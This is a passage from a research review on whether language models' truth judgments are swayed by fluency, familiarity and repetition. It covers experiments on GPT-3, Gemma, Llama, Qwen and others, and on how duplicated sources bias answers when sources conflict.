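Models also learned consistent errors in ordinary text just as well as accurate text. Krestnikov swapped names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan", and trained models on equal numbers of real and altered paragraphs. The models assigned the real paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of new pairs.

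Errors that varied at random did less well. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 78% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the incorrect solution in the training data, but 59% when the comparison included every error that could have appeared there. Most of the correct solution's apparent advantage came from the model spreading the remaining probability over many different errors. Reber and Unkelbach used their pyramid example to make a similar point about people, that the truth is repeated more often than any one error when people make different errors, but not when everyone makes the same one.

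These results support the first premise but do not test the second, because the outcome measured was the probability of a solution rather than a judgment of whether it was correct.

### Familiar names

A model may also be more or less familiar with the people, places and things that a statement names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal features of Google's Gemma 2 that distinguish known entities, such as Sony, from unknown ones, such as the invented "Glibberthorn plant".

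*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) looked for a similar signal in twelve models, using 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones. A probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, separated real from invented entities in all four model families when applied just before the model began its answer. In the seven models with extensive training on Polish, the probe's score also rose with the entity's Wikipedia page views, with average correlations from 0.28 to 0.57. The average correlations for the other five models were at most 0.11.

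The model's internal signal of familiarity affected its behavior in at least one case, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka altered the model's internal state to change how familiar entities registered. Making well-known entities register as less familiar raised its refusals to answer about them from 24% to 100%, and making unknown entities register as more familiar lowered its refusals from 73% to zero. This signal is closer to the human account than perplexity is, because it reflects familiarity within the model and influences the response.

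But declining to describe an athlete differs from judging a claim about the athlete false. Familiar names can also appear in false claims, such as "Paris is in Japan." Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), concluded that familiarity with an entity and the reliability of answers about it are distinct and change differently with model size. To test whether the signal affects truth judgments, an experimenter could alter it in the same way and then ask the model to judge true and false claims about the entity.

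### Copying from the prompt

Repeating a statement within a prompt can make it more probable to a language model, even if the statement never appeared in the training data. Transformers contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They make the statement's words easier to predict the second time, much as repetition makes a statement easier for people to read.

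*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly models follow patterns in the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several algebra problems that all had the answer 83, followed by one with the answer 16. The tests covered many saved versions of the open model OLMo3 from different points in its training. The 7-billion-parameter model tended to follow the pattern, and in a letter-counting task it got almost no answers right at any stage of training.

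The version with 32 billion parameters did better, but unpredictably. In a related test, the earlier answers counted upwards (1, 2, 3), and the model had to solve the last problem instead of continuing the sequence. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable throughout training. A single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how checkpoints from nearby points in training would respond to repetition.

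Copying makes the words of a repeated statement more probable, but it does not necessarily make the verdict "true" more probable. The experiments in the next two sections test whether repetition in a prompt also affects the verdict.

### Do truth judgments draw on likelihood?

A model that called probable statements true would often be wrong about statements containing "not". For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability under Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions.

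Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on text that made no factual claims, to distinguish passages ending in the most probable token from passages ending in the 100th most probable. These probes were good at telling true Spanish translations from false ones, but did worse than chance on sets of statements in which the probable ones tended to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better. The models' internal states therefore contain information about truth beyond likelihood.

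Training could produce such information because errors cluster within documents. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), annotators labelled 2.1% of the event mentions in a set of news articles as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected if the labels were independent. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether the document has been accurate so far.

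Another experiment by Marks and Tegmark suggests that likelihood still contributes to the model's verdict. They calculated the average difference in internal state between probable and improbable endings. Adding this difference while LLaMA-2-13B processed false claims about Spanish words closed 70% of the gap between its verdicts on false and true statements. Subtracting it while the model processed true statements closed 54% of the gap in the other direction. In the 70B model, the figures were 68% and 27%. A difference calculated instead from true and false statements about cities, with and without "not", closed between 81% and 97% of the gap.

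This tests the second premise quite directly, since it changes an internal marker of likelihood without changing the statement or its truth. However, the result depends on how the marker is extracted. A second method applied to the same texts closed only 5% and 8% of the gap in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark also tested the intervention only on Spanish translations, where the probable statements and the true ones are nearly the same, so the marker may have carried some information about truth.

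Wen and colleagues found that a model's verdicts can follow plausibility at some stages of training and truth at others. Their prompts gave examples in which plausibility and truth agree, such as the obviously false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The models then judged surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during training. Because the examples fit both judging by plausibility and judging by truth, the test shows only which rule a model adopted from them, not how it judges claims without examples. A claim can also sound true to a person without being probable under the model.

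*Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposes using likelihood to test whether claims are true. The method puts relevant evidence in the prompt and treats high perplexity as a sign that a claim is false, because true claims should share more words with the evidence. By the same reasoning, a misleading source would make a falsehood that matches it look true.

Both premises could be true even if presentation has little effect on verdicts. A verdict on "Paris is in France" may depend on how strongly "Paris" predicts "France". Unusual word order or a typo in another word would raise the sentence's perplexity but might leave that association intact. The conclusion follows only if presentation changes the part of the likelihood that verdicts depend on.

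### When wording becomes less familiar

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of statements and measured how well ten models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, still separated true from false. The statements came from four test sets, ranging from simple facts about cities and animals to exam questions paired with a right or wrong answer.

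Haller and colleagues added typos or stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French or Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have". These changes should preserve a statement's truth value. The researchers also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

They read out truth in three ways. The first two were a linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network) on the model's internal state at the end of the statement. For the third, they gave the model six examples, asked it whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the answers "correct" and "incorrect".

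Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the probes could adapt to the new wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) instead trained an honesty probe only on the original questions and then tested it on paraphrases. The probe's performance fell from almost perfect to barely above chance. That drop could reflect a narrow probe rather than a change in what the model represents, which Haller and colleagues' design is better suited to detect.

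The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All three readouts of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the simple facts in their original wording. The AUC fell as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose. The table gives the slope of this relationship for the simple facts, and a more negative slope means the AUC fell faster.

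| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
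| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

The slopes are useful for comparing models but don't measure how many points of AUC each model lost. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, yet some are below −1, which is impossible in a regression with one predictor if both variables are standardized.

Haller and colleagues conclude that separation degrades in every model, but the Gemma-3 models are near exceptions. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, the Gemma-3 slopes for the non-linear probe were 0.29 and 0.08, with standard errors at least as large as the slopes. A flat slope can mean that odd wording has little effect on a model or that the readout worked poorly from the start. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, started at an AUC of only 0.59 and had little room to fall, so Haller and colleagues left it out when they compared model sizes.

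Size had opposite effects on the probes and on the answers. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slopes of any Llama model with both probes, but its own answers degraded less than those of the 3B and 8B models. The answers are closer than the probe results to what a user of a language model judge would see.

Haller and colleagues also checked whether perplexity reflects the training data, which is public for OLMo. They counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement appeared in that data. Across versions of the simple facts, higher counts went with lower perplexity (correlation −0.69), and separation fell as the counts fell. This supports the first premise of the argument for fluency in models.

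Perplexity did not explain the effect of every change. In Llama 3.1 8B, translation hardly raised perplexity but reduced the non-linear probe's AUC more than the other changes did. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the probes' AUC, although it made the model's own answers less accurate. Subjects with low perplexity were not more robust either. World history had an average perplexity of 8.5 and a slope of −2.04, compared with 19.3 and −0.20 for electrical engineering. Part of the difference in slope may be because the AUC for electrical engineering was only 0.64 before any changes.

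None of these results shows a shift toward "true". The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if odd wording made every statement seem less true by the same amount. A lower AUC means that the scores separate true statements from false ones less well, as with the garbled statements in the previous section's invented example. In people, repetition and print contrast mostly change how true a statement seems, without making people much worse at telling true from false. Typos can also destroy information. A typo in the name of a city might make a person judge the claim less accurately too, for reasons unrelated to fluency.

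The model's own answers could also reveal a bias against unfamiliar wording, if the average probability of "correct" fell for both true and false statements as perplexity rose.

### Unfamiliar statements in the context

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) varied the familiarity of the text around a claim instead of the claim itself. They used statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some had names from fiction, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others had computer-generated names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The 21 models generally gave the generated names lower probabilities, which is consistent with those names being less familiar.

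Each prompt contained 100 such statements, then a true statement and a question about whether it was true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues counted a retraction when a model accepted the true statement without the 100 added statements but not with them. The table shows the median share of accepted statements that models retracted.

| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
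| Generated names with the spelling patterns of real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Generated names with the spelling patterns of fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Names from fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Names from fiction, in statements true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The difference was less clear for a third set, about medical treatments. Dies and colleagues also retrained probes to treat the added statements as true, and these probes reclassified less than 8% of the true statements in every set as not true. The models' answers therefore changed far more than the probes' classifications.

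Dies and colleagues measured retractions only on true statements, so the retractions could reflect either bias or lost discrimination. Some evidence points to bias, because with generated names in the prompt, models were often also less likely to start accepting true statements they had originally rejected. This would be expected if they had become less likely to answer "true" in general. Such a shift may even be sensible after 100 statements about places that don't exist.

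The study is therefore only indirect evidence about fluency, which concerns the claim being judged. An exploratory analysis gives more direct evidence: in 15 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included a group about rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine". A language model proposed these groupings and the researchers reviewed them, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis about familiarity than as a measured effect.

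### Larger models and reasoning

Neither Haller and colleagues nor Dies and colleagues tested reasoning models, and their largest models had 70 billion and 73 billion parameters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) includes the larger GPT-4.1 and several small Qwen-3 models with reasoning switched on or off. It compares how often each of three labels occurred for the original questions with how often it occurred in a majority vote over paraphrases. For GPT-4.1, no label's share changed by more than 2.6 percentage points. For Qwen-3 4B, the largest change was 3.6 points without reasoning and 3.2 with it. For Qwen-3 0.6B, reasoning reduced the largest change from 8.7 points to 0.7.

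These averages are reassuring, but opposite changes to individual questions can cancel out, and a majority vote hides the effect of any one unlucky wording. Paraphrases may also differ little in perplexity. A stronger test would give a reasoning model several wordings of the same true and false claims, chosen to differ widely in perplexity under that model, and compare its verdicts on both kinds of claim.

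## Truth ratings by language models after earlier exposure

Griffin and colleagues ran the first direct test of the illusory truth effect in a language model. They gave the same experiment to 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and to 1,000 simulated participants, each consisting of two prompts to GPT-3.

They wrote about 200 statements, rated them for truth, interest, importance and sentiment, and kept 100 that varied widely on all four. Unlike most sets used with people, this one included some clearly false statements, such as "Mark Chapman assassinated JFK". (Chapman killed John Lennon.)

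Each participant rated 32 statements in the exposure phase and 32 in the test phase, with 16 statements appearing in both. Each rating was for one attribute, on a scale from 1 to 6. A participant might rate how interesting a statement was and later how true it was, or rate its truth both times. People finished the whole experiment in about ten minutes, so the two phases were only minutes apart.

### Giving GPT-3 an exposure phase

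Griffin and colleagues ruled out showing GPT-3 the statements in one prompt and asking for truth ratings in a separate one, because GPT-3 has no memory between prompts. They also rejected training it further on the statements, because that seemed more like learning facts at school than like reading a statement a few minutes earlier.

They also considered adding the test to the end of the first prompt and GPT-3's answers. But GPT-3 rated long lists reliably only if it copied out each statement first, so the test prompt would have contained every exposed statement twice and taken up too much of the 4,000 tokens that GPT-3 could handle.

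GPT-3 then received a new prompt containing a summary of the first phase, followed by a request for new ratings. The summary included, for example, that GPT-3 had rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as 2, or quite uninteresting. Each statement from the first phase therefore appeared in the test prompt beside GPT-3's earlier rating.

GPT-3's ratings of new statements correlated with people's, but GPT-3 answered "definitely true" much more often. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, compared with 2.0 from people. The experiment therefore compares how much exposure changed the ratings, not how accurate they were.

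### Offset and tilt

Griffin and colleagues averaged each statement's ratings with and without earlier exposure, then fitted a straight line to the 100 pairs of averages:

*r*′ = *r* + offset + tilt × (*r* − 3.5)

Here *r* is a statement's average rating when new, *r*′ is its average rating after exposure, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the gain in rating for a statement that rates 3.5 when new. The tilt describes how the gain depends on the original rating. If the tilt is zero, every statement gains the same amount, and if it is negative, statements with higher original ratings gain less.

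The table gives the results for statements that participants had first rated on a different attribute.

| Attribute in the test | Offset, people | Offset, GPT-3 | Tilt, people | Tilt, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.19 |

Earlier exposure raised truth ratings for both people and GPT-3. The 95% confidence interval for the truth offset was 0.12 to 0.39 for people and 0.22 to 0.95 for GPT-3. These intervals overlap, so GPT-3's effect may not have been larger. No other offset differed significantly from zero. GPT-3's interval for truth was above its intervals for the other three attributes, which is good evidence against a mere exposure effect.

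The tilt for truth was negative in both groups. According to the fitted line, exposure raises a GPT-3 rating of 2 to 2.81 and a rating of 5 to 5.27, narrowing the gap between them from 3 points to 2.46. Besides making GPT-3 more inclined to rate statements as true, exposure may therefore have made it slightly worse at telling true statements from false ones. This regression cannot test that possibility, because it does not include whether each statement is actually true.

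The line also predicts the largest gains for the statements that seem least true, but Lacassagne and colleagues found very small gains for absurd claims that people firmly rejected. A straight line cannot represent a gain that is largest in the middle of the scale and shrinks at both ends, so the tilt is a poor guide to gains at the extremes.

GPT-3's tilts for sentiment and importance were both −0.19, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Exposure thus changed these ratings too, raising low ones and lowering high ones. The summary at the start of the test prompt may have caused this, because it put a number from a different scale next to each exposed statement. If GPT-3's new ratings moved toward those numbers, high ratings would tend to fall and low ones to rise.

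When participants rated truth in both phases, the offset was −0.07 for people and 0.00 for GPT-3, and neither differed significantly from zero. This fits the earlier research on people, but GPT-3 may have copied its first rating. The confidence interval for GPT-3's offset also ran from −0.36 to 0.44, so its effect could still be larger than the one in people.

### GPT-3 and human feedback

Griffin and colleagues mistakenly describe text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 they used, as trained purely on text, without human feedback. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, citing OpenAI's documentation. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a news report on the release, also describes the model as trained with human feedback.

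The error matters for explaining the result. If GPT-3 had learned only from text, the effect would have to come from patterns in that text or from the model's design. With human feedback, it could also come from the preferences of the people who gave the feedback. Running the same experiment on the base model, which was trained without human feedback, could have separated these explanations.

### Repeated posts in a news feed

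Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer but small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They wanted to know whether such models could stand in for people in simulations of how misinformation spreads on social media.

Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts. One of the 100 statements appeared as a post in every feed, and 15 others appeared once each. The model could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones on one attribute, from 1 to 7. Bouleimen and colleagues used ten sets of feeds for each statement and ran each set three times. They dropped 155 of the 336,000 ratings, nearly all from GPT-5-nano, which sometimes declined to rate a statement or kept responding as a social media user.

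The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

| Attribute | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

Repetition raised Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by about a point, roughly twice the average effect in people. It had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings but lowered its interest ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that repetition may have made GPT-5-nano mildly sceptical. However, its truth ratings did not detectably fall, and it could lose interest in a post after five appearances without doubting it.

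Llama's gain of 0.10 is less certain than its standard error of about 0.03 suggests. That error comes from the statistical model behind the table, which treats repetition as affecting every statement equally and counts the three nearly identical runs of each set of feeds as separate evidence. When Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted the offset and tilt regression to one average per statement, the standard error of Llama's truth offset was about 0.12 at the lower of two randomness settings. With an error of that size, an average gain of 0.10 could easily be chance. The gains for Gemma and Qwen are large enough to be convincing with either method.

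The experiment also confounds repetition with the model's own earlier responses. If a model shares a post approvingly in several feeds, those responses are still in the conversation when it rates the post. A high truth rating might then reflect consistency with its earlier approval rather than repeated exposure. Having the model read the feeds without responding would rule this out.

Ratings also depended heavily on the other posts in the feeds. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for 25% of the variance in ratings and differences between statements for 24%, while repetition, attribute and choice of model together accounted for 6%. A test that used a single set of feeds could therefore give a misleading estimate for any one statement.

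### Is Gemma's effect specific to truth?

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They classify Qwen's result as a mere exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings.

The two models differed less than this suggests, because repetition significantly raised all four kinds of rating in both. In Gemma, sentiment ratings rose by 0.70 and importance ratings by 0.61, so most of the 0.98-point gain in truth could come from a general tendency to rate repeated posts higher. Compared with those two attributes, only about 0.3 to 0.4 points of the gain are specific to truth. GPT-3 showed no comparable general rise.

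The remaining difference between Gemma's truth and importance gains partly depends on where the ratings started. For a statement at the midpoint of the scale, the regression estimates a gain of 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance when the model's output was set to be more random, and 0.92 and 0.82 when it was set to be less random. The average gains differ more because Gemma rated new statements higher for importance than for truth (about 4.5 and 3.8 on the fitted lines), and statements that already rated highly gained less.

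A safer reading is that Gemma shows a general repetition effect that may be somewhat stronger for truth. Qwen's truth ratings also rose more than its interest and sentiment ratings, so "mere exposure" does not perfectly describe its result either.

Bouleimen and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training decisions rather than size or model family alone. That is plausible, but the four models come from four developers and differ in size, training data and human feedback all at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters.

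### Unrelated passages and false claims

A model can also become more likely to accept a claim after reading text that never mentions it. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five models with downloadable weights to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy and nine true counterparts. Before some questions, the models read a passage about an everyday activity unrelated to wind energy.

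The passages increased acceptance of the false claims in all five models. Averaged over the models, acceptance of each false claim rose by about 4 to 27 percentage points. Acceptance of true statements hardly changed on average, and the increase for false claims was 14.22 points larger than the change for true statements.

The increase may come from having any unrelated text before the question, since the comparison prompts contained no passage. It is not an illusory truth effect, because the claims did not appear earlier in the prompt. The passages also did not repeat the claims' wording or introduce their subject, so they could not have made the claims more familiar.

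False alarms rose while hits stayed about the same, which looks partly like a reduced ability to tell true statements from false ones. But the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, so hits had little room to rise. If a passage raised acceptance of a false claim from 30% to 44%, the same shift on the probit scale would raise acceptance of a true statement only from 89% to about 95%. A uniform shift toward accepting statements would therefore raise hits much less than false alarms, though the rise in hits should still be visible.

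This kind of effect from extra text cannot explain the repetition results, because Griffin and colleagues and Bouleimen and colleagues both had models rate repeated and new statements after the same earlier text.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to testing mere exposure. The models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so each task had one correct answer. Before choosing, they read a review that praised or criticized something irrelevant about a product, such as its packaging. When the review was about a wrong product, the models became more likely to choose it whether the review praised it (by 19 percentage points) or criticized it (by 17).

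Reviews of the correct product did not help it in the same way. Praise left its chances of being chosen almost unchanged, and criticism reduced them by 2.4 points. The lack of benefit may be a ceiling effect, because the models already chose the correct product about nine times out of ten. The experiment measured choices, so it does not show whether an extra mention makes a claim about a product seem truer.

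### Evidence on frontier models

The models in both repetition experiments were far behind the current frontier. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, and the four newer models are small. Bouleimen and colleagues chose them partly for their speed and note that larger models might behave differently, for instance because safety training could suppress human-like biases.

Zheng and colleagues did test more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but only on everyday decisions with no single correct answer, such as whether an organization should check something once more before going ahead. Without any added passage, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50% of the time. It almost never did so after an account of things going wrong, such as defects or delays. Such accounts lowered Claude Opus 4.7's rate from 41% to about 1%, while accounts of things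 going well raised it to 83%.

Greater capability did not stop surrounding text from affecting these models in this test, which was run with reasoning switched off. When Zheng and colleagues switched reasoning on in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the passages had a larger effect. But a story about past defects might reasonably make someone more careful, whereas repeating a statement adds no reason to believe it. A model could therefore respond strongly to such stories without rating repeated statements as truer.

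Huang and colleagues' CogBias benchmark lists "Familiarity & Fluency (Illusory Truth)" as one of its 11 categories of bias, in a family of biases about how information is presented. However, they measured that family only by the effect of option order and did not collect truth ratings of repeated statements.

They also looked for signs of this family inside two of the models. Both versions of each prompt stated that vivid or recent events are easier to recall. One version added that such events often feel more likely than they are, and the other that ease of recall is not a reliable guide. Probes distinguished the two versions with 98% accuracy on average, which shows that the models represented the difference in wording. But the experiment did not make any event easier for a model to recall than another, so it provides no evidence that models treat ease as a sign of truth.

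### Bias, imitation or a reasonable reading

When repetition raises a model's truth rating, the model may be making an error of judgment, imitating how people respond, or drawing a sensible inference from the prompt. Griffin and colleagues propose several such explanations, which can be true together. A "mechanistic" explanation describes how the earlier statement changes the model's internal processing. A "parrot" explanation traces the effect to patterns left in the training text by people who believed what they had often heard. An "accidental" explanation is that the model has learned a pattern that the training text does not really contain.

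The "meaning" explanation is the closest to reasonable. If people often call statements "true" when they have heard them before, a model may learn prior exposure as part of the word's meaning. This would explain the rating but not make it correct, because a user who asks whether a claim is true wants to know about the facts, not how often the claim has appeared.

The news feed gives a model better grounds for changing its rating. A post that keeps appearing may be popular, and popular posts could be slightly more reliable than others. It could also be advertising or propaganda, in which case repetition should lower the rating. The exposure phase for GPT-3 gives much weaker grounds, since how interesting a statement seemed is not evidence of its truth. Researchers could test whether a model is making a reasonable inference from repetition by telling it that they chose the repeated statements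 at random and that half were false. If the ratings still rose, the model could not be responding to a plausible signal in the prompt.

Imitation is a serious possibility because language models can reproduce many findings from psychology. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects. GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and it sometimes produced a significant effect where the original study found none.

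Griffin and colleagues saw similar exaggeration in a second experiment, on a news article about falling purchasing power. In an earlier study of 7,286 people in 15 countries, readers had unexpectedly found the article 0.12 points less persuasive on a seven-point scale when it blamed immigrants. With GPT-3, the reduction was 0.93 points. The human study appeared in 2020, so GPT-3's training text may have included its results. However, GPT-3 did not reproduce the study's finding that readers who felt deprived were more willing to act after reading the versions that blamed politicians or immigrants.

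Imitation explains the results from the four newer models less well. The illusory truth effect is well known, so a model imitating the textbook account should raise its truth ratings without changing its importance ratings. None of the four did this. Llama came closest, but its truth ratings rose very little and its other ratings fell. The models might still be imitating how people talk about familiar posts, rather than the results of laboratory experiments.

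An experiment on a model that is used as a judge should include false statements that the model reliably rejects without earlier exposure. If repetition alone made the model accept some of them, and its acceptance of matched true statements rose too little to compensate, the error would matter to users whether or not the model had learned it from people.

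## Repeated claims in the prompt when sources conflict

In the repetition experiments described so far, nothing in the prompt contradicted the repeated statement. In practice, a language model often has to choose between documents that disagree, such as two web pages with different dates of birth for the same person. A third page that repeats one of the dates should make that date more credible only if it adds evidence.

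Suppose a civil registry lists a woman's birth year as 1986, and her cousin says it was 1987. One of them is right, and nothing else favours either year. If the registry is right 80% of the time, its record favours 1986 by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the cousin is right 70% of the time, the cousin's statement favours 1987 by a factor of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The odds for 1986 are therefore 4/2.33, or about 1.7 to 1.

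| Evidence for 1987 | Odds for 1986 | Probability of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| The cousin's statement | 4 / 2.33 = 1.71 | 63% |
| The cousin's statement, quoted twice | 4 / (2.33 × 1) = 1.71 | 63% |
| The cousin and an equally reliable, independent friend | 4 / (2.33 × 2.33) = 0.73 | 42% |

The second quotation contributes a factor of 1, because it is just as likely to appear whether the cousin is right or wrong. The friend contributes another factor of 2.33, which makes 1987 the more probable year. On a logarithmic scale, where contributions are summed, the cousin and the friend each add log(2.33) = 0.85, and a copy adds 0.

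Reports can also be partly dependent, as when two reporters separately interview the same witness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to, if each is right 65% of the time. The answer is three if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. Under the grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), two articles about the same event count as independent if their writers gathered the facts separately, but not if one paraphrases the other.

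### Government, newspapers and individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between conflicting sources. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building, product or other entity. The tables were identical except for one value; for example, one gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to pick a date by answering A or B. Because the entities were invented, the models could not know the answer from training. Schuster and colleagues made 7,440 such conflicts and checked that the models had no general tendency to choose the original values over the altered ones.

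The sources were also invented, so a model's associations with particular real newspapers or agencies could not affect the result. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, named people and social media users such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

To measure source preference, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of an answer with and without the source names:

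source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 48% without sources. If that probability is 60% when a government agency supports A and a newspaper supports B, the model's preference for the government is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the conflicts. They showed the tables in both orders because many of the models strongly favoured one position.

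Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people or social media users). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured information with a source over information labelled "No source available". They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just responding to large numbers.

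### One source twice, or two sources once

Schuster and colleagues then made a government agency's claim conflict with one from social media users, and varied how the users' claim appeared. The table shows each version's change in average source preference, in percentage points, from a baseline of one user and one table.

| Social media claim | Users | Copies of the table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
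| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

All the models favoured the social media claim over the government's when the prompt contained two copies of the table, even if both copies came from the same user. They kept favouring the government's claim when there were two users but only one table.

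Copying one user's table affected the models' answers more than naming a second user above the same table did, which suggests that the models were responding to the repeated text rather than following the majority. The two versions with two users also contain the same evidence, so the answer should not depend on whether the table appears once or twice, whether a reader thinks the second user is independent or suspects that one copied the other.

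The shared table may understate the effect of a real majority, because a second username in a table heading is easy to overlook. An overlooked username would not explain why a second copy from the same user moved the models by 30 points.

The effect also appeared when the repeated claim had no source. It was strongest when neither claim had a source, which suggests that a credible source weakens the effect somewhat.

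Schuster and colleagues compare this bias to the illusory truth effect. Their experiment measures something slightly different, because the model chooses between two claims in view, whereas people in the classic experiments rate one claim from memory. The experiment also cannot show whether repetition makes a model worse at telling true claims from false ones, since neither date of birth is true.

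### Copies of news reports

A model can respond differently when it judges a single claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models news reports from invented outlets and asked whether the claim in them was true. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims about invented people.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
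|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

Llama and phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted claims much more often when three outlets carried copies of the same report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance did not rise significantly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. When the three reports were worded differently, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the claims. Accepting them may be reasonable, although different wording does not prove that anyone checked the facts separately.

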